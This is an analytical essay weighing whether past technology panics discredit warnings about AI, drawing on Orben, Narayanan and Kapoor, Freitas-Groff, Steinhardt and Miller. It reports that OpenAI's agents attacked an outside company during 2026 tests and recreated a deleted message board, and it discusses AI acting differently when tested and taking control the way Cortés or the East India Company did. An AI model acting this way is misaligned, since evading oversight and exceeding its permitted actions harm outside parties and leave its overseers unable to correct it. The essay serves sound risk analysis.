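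The two leaders also say they want more. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", though he gave no details and has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT after concluding that neither could win a nuclear war, and a president who expects to win the AI race has less reason to accept limits on AI.

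Rivals can take smaller steps before they trust each other. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, five years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz recommend this kind of measure while a full treaty is not achievable. Such a channel requires no inspectors or chip counts, and it could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and the first country's government had to explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

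## Do past false alarms show that warnings about AI are wrong?

Governments have little reason to pay for inspections or accept limits on AI if the danger is imaginary. Sceptics point out that new technologies have frightened people for centuries, usually without good reason. In the eighteenth century, moralists worried that novels would corrupt young readers. In the twentieth, parents and doctors worried about radio, comic books, television and video games.

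If people raise the alarm about nearly every new technology, and warnings about AI are of the same kind, then those warnings are only weak evidence of danger. Suppose that five of every 100 technologies do serious harm, and that people panic about all five but also about 70 of the 95 harmless ones. Only five of the 75 alarms are then right, so hearing an alarm should raise our estimate of the danger from 5% to just under 7%.

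### The cycle of technology panics

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), explains why these panics recur. A technology panic is a wave of public alarm that fades without anyone establishing that the technology is harmful. Orben divides the cycle into four stages, and American radio illustrates most of them.

In the stage Amy Orben calls panic creation, a technology spreads quickly and people blame it for problems they already worry about. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 1.5 million a year later and 44 million by 1940. Children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

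The next stage is political outsourcing, in which politicians win attention by opposing the technology but leave scientists to find a solution. Television is a better example of this than radio, because scientists played only a small part in the debate about radio. An American task force concluded that violence on television was a major cause of violence in society, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

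Orben calls the third stage "wheel reinvention". Researchers begin by asking whether the technology harms children in general, and slowly learn that the answer depends on the child and the programme. By 1941 one researcher was asking whether radio affected children of different ages differently. But the field had no shared theory to help researchers build on such findings, so they started again with television, and later with video games and social media.

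In the last stage, research has progressed too slowly to guide policy, and people start worrying about a newer technology instead. Radio dramas once worried parents, for example, but few parents today would object if their children gave up their phones for them.

Orben's account helps the sceptics, because little of what drives the cycle depends on whether a technology is dangerous. But it also reveals a gap in their argument, since nobody established whether many of the "false alarms" on their lists were false. The panic over radio, for example, ended because people lost interest, not because anyone showed that Preston was wrong. She had found that children who followed more crime dramas slept worse and were more nervous. The dramas may have upset them, or nervous children may have liked crime dramas.

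Orben thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a harmful technology, and she wants faster research so that society can catch it early. She cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, people have built so much around it that controlling it is slow and expensive.

### AI as a normal technology

The most careful case for treating AI like earlier technologies is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their argument relies more on how slowly technologies spread than on the failure of old warnings. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it made them much more productive, because owners first had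 to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Similarly, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have decades to notice problems and adapt.

They accept that AI's abilities may keep growing but expect people to stay in charge through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. An asteroid posed the same kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

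One common fear is that an AI system would pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if the robot stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this reasoning. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in tests, before the company had trusted them with anything important. But they attacked an outside company during those tests, and OpenAI took weeks to act on the first signs of trouble. A system that behaves better when it recognises a test could also pass the early trials and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI itself to help detect it. They may be right, but we can't judge that from the history of electricity,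 because dynamos didn't behave differently during inspections.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised their position a little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, because the word "normal" may have led readers to think they considered AI's effects predictable. They made a more important concession in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) by the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but not about its dangers. In their reply, they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganise before doing harm. Slow adoption therefore protects people less from misuse than from unemployment.

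Kapoor and Narayanan think society can cope with AI, as it did with computer worms. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, but programmers learned to find and repair flaws faster, and there was no need to restrict who could own a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar investment in the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control it without aligning it, and that a "speculative" risk deserves low priority. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it. This is correct, since a reservoir can fill for years before its dam bursts in an afternoon. But it shows only that a slow start doesn't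 rule out a sudden disaster later, not that one will happen.

### Some warnings were right

In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using it before the public and the government noticed. He was right. Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so in 2021. The Franck Report also correctly predicted a nuclear arms race.

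A few correct warnings like these don't refute the sceptics, because people who warn too readily will still sometimes be right. The correct warnings matter only if people at the time could have told them from the false ones. In Henderson's case they could, because doctors already knew that lead was a poison and several workers had died making the additive. Preston, by contrast, had an association that she could not explain.

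Who raises the alarm also matters. Suppose the makers of those 100 imaginary technologies warn the public about three of the five harmful ones and five of the 95 harmless ones. Three of their eight warnings, or 38%, would be right. Orben quotes a paediatrician, the director of a child-study association and journalists on the dangers of radio, but no radio engineers. By contrast, some of the most serious warnings about AI come from people who build it.

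But the people building AI are not neutral. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. A company may also benefit if investors think its product is frighteningly powerful. A warning from AI's builders is probably worth more than Preston's, but nobody knows by how much.

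### Harms that people prevented

Some predictions of disaster fail because people act on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the layer is slowly recovering. Narayanan and Kapoor list older examples in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them, including American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early airlines.

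However, anyone whose prediction has failed can say that the warning prevented the disaster. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong. Countries that had done much less also had few problems. This suggests some of the money was wasted, although those countries may have relied less on old software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The claim that warnings prevented harm is stronger for CFCs because scientists could measure both the gases and the damage to the ozone layer.

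This reply therefore succeeds when someone can show what would have happened without the warning. But it also supports the view that ordinary institutions can manage a dangerous technology, and it is unclear whether they could manage AI as they did earlier technologies. Governments usually regulated steamboats and mines after many people had died, and learned from one accident how to prevent the next. They could do the same with AI if its first serious failures are limited and easy to see, but not if the first is a permanent loss of control, because nobody would then be able to apply the lesson.

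### What the lists leave out

People who list past panics tend to choose fears that now look silly. They include novels and comic books but leave out asbestos, leaded petrol and the machine-made cigarette. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year. A list that omits such cases can't show that technologies usually turn out to be harmless.

Some harmful technologies caused no alarm for decades. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped to introduce both leaded petrol and CFCs. Leaded petrol drew warnings almost immediately, but CFCs replaced poisonous refrigerants and seemed so safe that nobody discovered the danger for more than 40 years. The level of public alarm is therefore a poor guide to whether a technology is safe.

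### Tools that did not act for themselves

The history of passive tools is weak evidence about how well people can control a system that looks for ways around obstacles. A radio stopped reaching children once their parents switched it off, whereas OpenAI's agents set up a new message board after the company had erased the old one.

This reply works against anyone who uses the radio panic to dismiss warnings about runaway operation. It does not work for warnings about dependence, because people can come to rely on a tool that never acts for itself, as drivers do with satellite navigation. It also removes only one reason for confidence that AI agents will stay under control, and does not show that they will escape it.

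The early warnings about thinking machines don't belong on a list of false alarms either, because until recently nobody had built machines that could test them. Butler and Wiener gave no deadline, but in 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His mistake about the date is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but it doesn't show that such machines are harmless. Paul Christiano's warning will be easier to check, because in November 2026 he spoke of a high risk within three years. But even if the risk were 40%, there would be a 60% chance that nothing happened by the end of 2029.

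### Turning the record into a probability

The false-alarm argument can be made into a calculation. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past inventions that a reasonable person might have feared would end humanity. None has, but that doesn't show that the risk is zero, just as seven safe trips don't show that a new driver will never crash. To estimate her risk, she needs a way to combine her short record with what she believed beforehand.

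Statisticians call the earlier belief a prior. Freitas-Groff uses one called Beta(0.5, 0.5), and we can read the two numbers as imaginary experience. Before looking at history, he pretends to have seen half a disaster and half a harmless invention. He then adds the real record. If *n* inventions have come and gone without causing extinction, the tally is half a disaster and *n* + 0.5 harmless inventions, or *n* + 1 cases in all. The estimated risk from the next invention is the share of disasters in that total:

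0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

One way of counting gives 81 inventions, so the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.61%. Another gives about seven, so the estimate is about 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.25%. (Freitas-Groff's own figure is 6.33% because his estimated count is slightly below seven.) If he counts broad categories instead of single inventions, there are nine, and the estimate is 5%. The same history gives estimates that vary tenfold because people can disagree about what counts as one threatening invention.

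The prior matters just as much. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by an invention, so the 0.5 on top of the fraction comes entirely from the prior. Starting with Beta(1, 1), which amounts to one imaginary disaster and one imaginary harmless invention, gives 1 ÷ 83, or 1.2%, which is almost double. Starting with a hundredth of a disaster and 0.99 of a harmless invention gives 0.01 ÷ 82, or about one in 8,200. We can't tell from the record alone which prior is right.

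Humanity's survival so far can show that some rates of extinction risk are too high to be likely. If each of 81 inventions had a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have a 94.5% chance of surviving any one of them, but only about a 1% chance of surviving all 81 (0.945^81 ≈ 0.01). A risk much above 5.5% per invention is therefore hard to reconcile with the record, if 81 is the right count. If only seven inventions were threatening, the same test rules out only risks above about 48%.

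Freitas-Groff suspects that these estimates are too high, because his prior starts with a 50% chance of extinction and ignores other evidence, such as how long humanity has survived. But even the lowest estimate adds up to a large risk as people keep inventing things. Under the same prior, after 81 harmless inventions, the chance that at least one of the next 81 would cause extinction is about 29%.

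The calculation also treats AI as no more dangerous than the other inventions on the list, but people who warn about AI believe it is more dangerous.

### Only survivors can count

A further problem with counting extinctions is that nobody survives to look back on one. This problem, called observer selection, is partly why the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider preferred the Moon's survival to the Earth's as evidence.

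If each of 81 inventions had a 5.5% chance of killing everyone on a planet, about ten out of 1,000 such planets would survive them all. Historians on those ten would find that no invention had ever killed everyone. Historians on planets where inventions carried no risk would find the same thing, so this record alone doesn't show that inventions are safe.

Philosophers still disagree about what a historian should conclude if she doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on. Some say she can conclude nothing, because she would see a perfect record on any planet where she was alive to look. On this view, the 81 harmless inventions offer no reassurance. Others say the calculation stands, because 1,000 of the 1,010 surviving planets are safe and hers is very probably one of them.

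Freitas-Groff notes that the problem is less serious for recent dangers such as nuclear war, because humanity has not lived with them long enough for its survival to be surprising. We can also avoid most of the problem by counting smaller disasters, because if a technology had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have written about it.

### Catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies AI, searched lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Larger catastrophes were rarer in a fairly regular way, and he estimates the rate for events that kill 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance over 25 years.

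Every event on the list was a war, a famine or an epidemic. Steinhardt concludes that being new does not by itself make a technology especially dangerous, since people have invented many technologies and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. This record supports the false-alarm argument better than the absence of human extinction does, because survivors would have recorded any catastrophe that a technology had caused.

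The evidence from Steinhardt's search is still weaker than it looks. Tobacco kills seven million people a year, or almost 0.9% of humanity in a decade. That is close to Steinhardt's threshold, but a search for wars and famines would miss a harm that kills people one at a time. Technology also contributed to some of the events he found. The two world wars would have killed far fewer people without industrial weapons, and European ships carried smallpox to the Americas. Steinhardt stresses that most catastrophes had several causes.

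He asks what the causes of past catastrophes and animal extinctions had in common, rather than using the record to dismiss warnings about AI. Apart from natural events such as changes in climate, these causes were mainly organisms that multiplied among victims with no defence against them, or groups of people who coordinated to take land, resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers can train them to work together. Few earlier technologies could do either; the Morris worm, for example, copied itself but could not make plans with its copies.

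Steinhardt therefore expects AI to add ten percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The 5% comes from history, but the extra ten points are his own judgement. The list of shared traits is a good reason to look more closely at AI, but we can't work out from it how much each trait adds to the danger.

### The choice of comparison decides the answer

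Inventions are only one of the groups to which AI might belong. Freitas-Groff tried several such reference classes. These are his weighted averages over 50 years:

| Past cases | What he estimated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species they drive extinct | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Cars, medicines and other products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
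| AI systems up to 2023 | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six, depending on how he combined the classes. The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ran from 5% to 60%. That control would not necessarily be hostile, because people might direct the AI or benefit from what it did.

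Choices within a single class can matter as much as the choice between classes. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so the extinction rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant species. But other great apes are also intelligent and, to Freitas-Groff's knowledge, have not driven anything extinct. The rate falls to 6.25% when averaged over the eight species of great ape, and to 0.11% when averaged over some 450 species of primate. The fossil record doesn't show which species are intelligent enough to include.

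Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still better than others, and that they at least show what someone must believe to reach a high or low estimate. Showing these assumptions seems the best use of his work. Someone who puts the risk at 0.005%, for example, has to think that AI is about as dangerous as known threats like asteroids. Freitas-Groff thinks this comparison gives too low an estimate, because asteroids don't seek out survivors, as an AI might.

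His figures date from 2023, before the AI agents of 2026. He had at most a few dozen fatal incidents for existing AI systems, and none of the statistical curves he tried fitted them. The later incidents killed nobody, so they would hardly change an estimate based on deaths. They matter because the agents found their own routes to a goal, which makes AI less like a faulty car and more like a new species or a rival organisation. We can't tell from these incidents how far to move the estimate.

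Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't estimate the risk of human extinction through AI from past events, because it would be unlike any of them. They say we can't use animal extinctions to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. Few changed their minds after months of trying to persuade one another.

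They are right that a government should not base a policy on such a number alone. But their objection applies equally to the false-alarm argument. If no past cases are similar enough to AI to give us a probability, then false alarms about radio and comic books can't show that the probability is low. Governments still have to choose between acting and doing nothing.

### Cases chosen because they went badly

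In 2026, the economist James Miller used extensive help from AI to compile a catalogue of 13 ways superintelligence could go wrong, matching each with historical precedents. He chose events that ended in disaster for somebody, unlike collectors of panics, who choose fears that came to nothing.

One of Miller's examples is Hernán Cortés, who arrived in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and had conquered the Aztec Empire by 1521. Miller credits Cortés's timing, use of terror and alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. Another example is the British East India Company, which began in 1600 as a trading firm and went on to collect taxes, command an army and govern much of India. Miller compares it to AI systems that companies introduce to manage trade or logistics but that end up controlling much more in practice.

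These cases do prove that a small force can defeat a much larger society, and that an organisation with narrow commercial aims can become a government without planning to. Cortés and the Company also pursued goals of their own, unlike the radios in the lists of panics, so one complaint about those lists does not apply to these cases.

Historical precedents can also suggest how control passes from one group to another, but only if we get the causes right. When Cortés defeated the Aztecs, he had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. Cortés's victory is therefore poor evidence about what superior intelligence can achieve, but it does show that an invader can recruit people who hope to gain from their rulers' defeat, and an AI system might find human allies in the same way.

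Miller's catalogue can't show how often such attempts succeed, because it leaves out the failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. He had similar weapons to Cortés and came from the same society, but he found no empire whose discontented subjects would fight for him.

The East India Company also failed at first. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask for pardon. It began to conquer Bengal only in 1757, when the empire had become much weaker. Comparing the two wars suggests that the Company's success depended on the strength of the state it faced as well as on its own ambition.

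To estimate how often serious warnings about technology come true, someone would have to collect all those made in a period such as 1900 to 1950, record exactly what each one predicted and by when, and only then check the outcomes. Freitas-Groff's count of inventions comes closest to such a test, but he already knew the outcomes when he decided which inventions would have seemed threatening.
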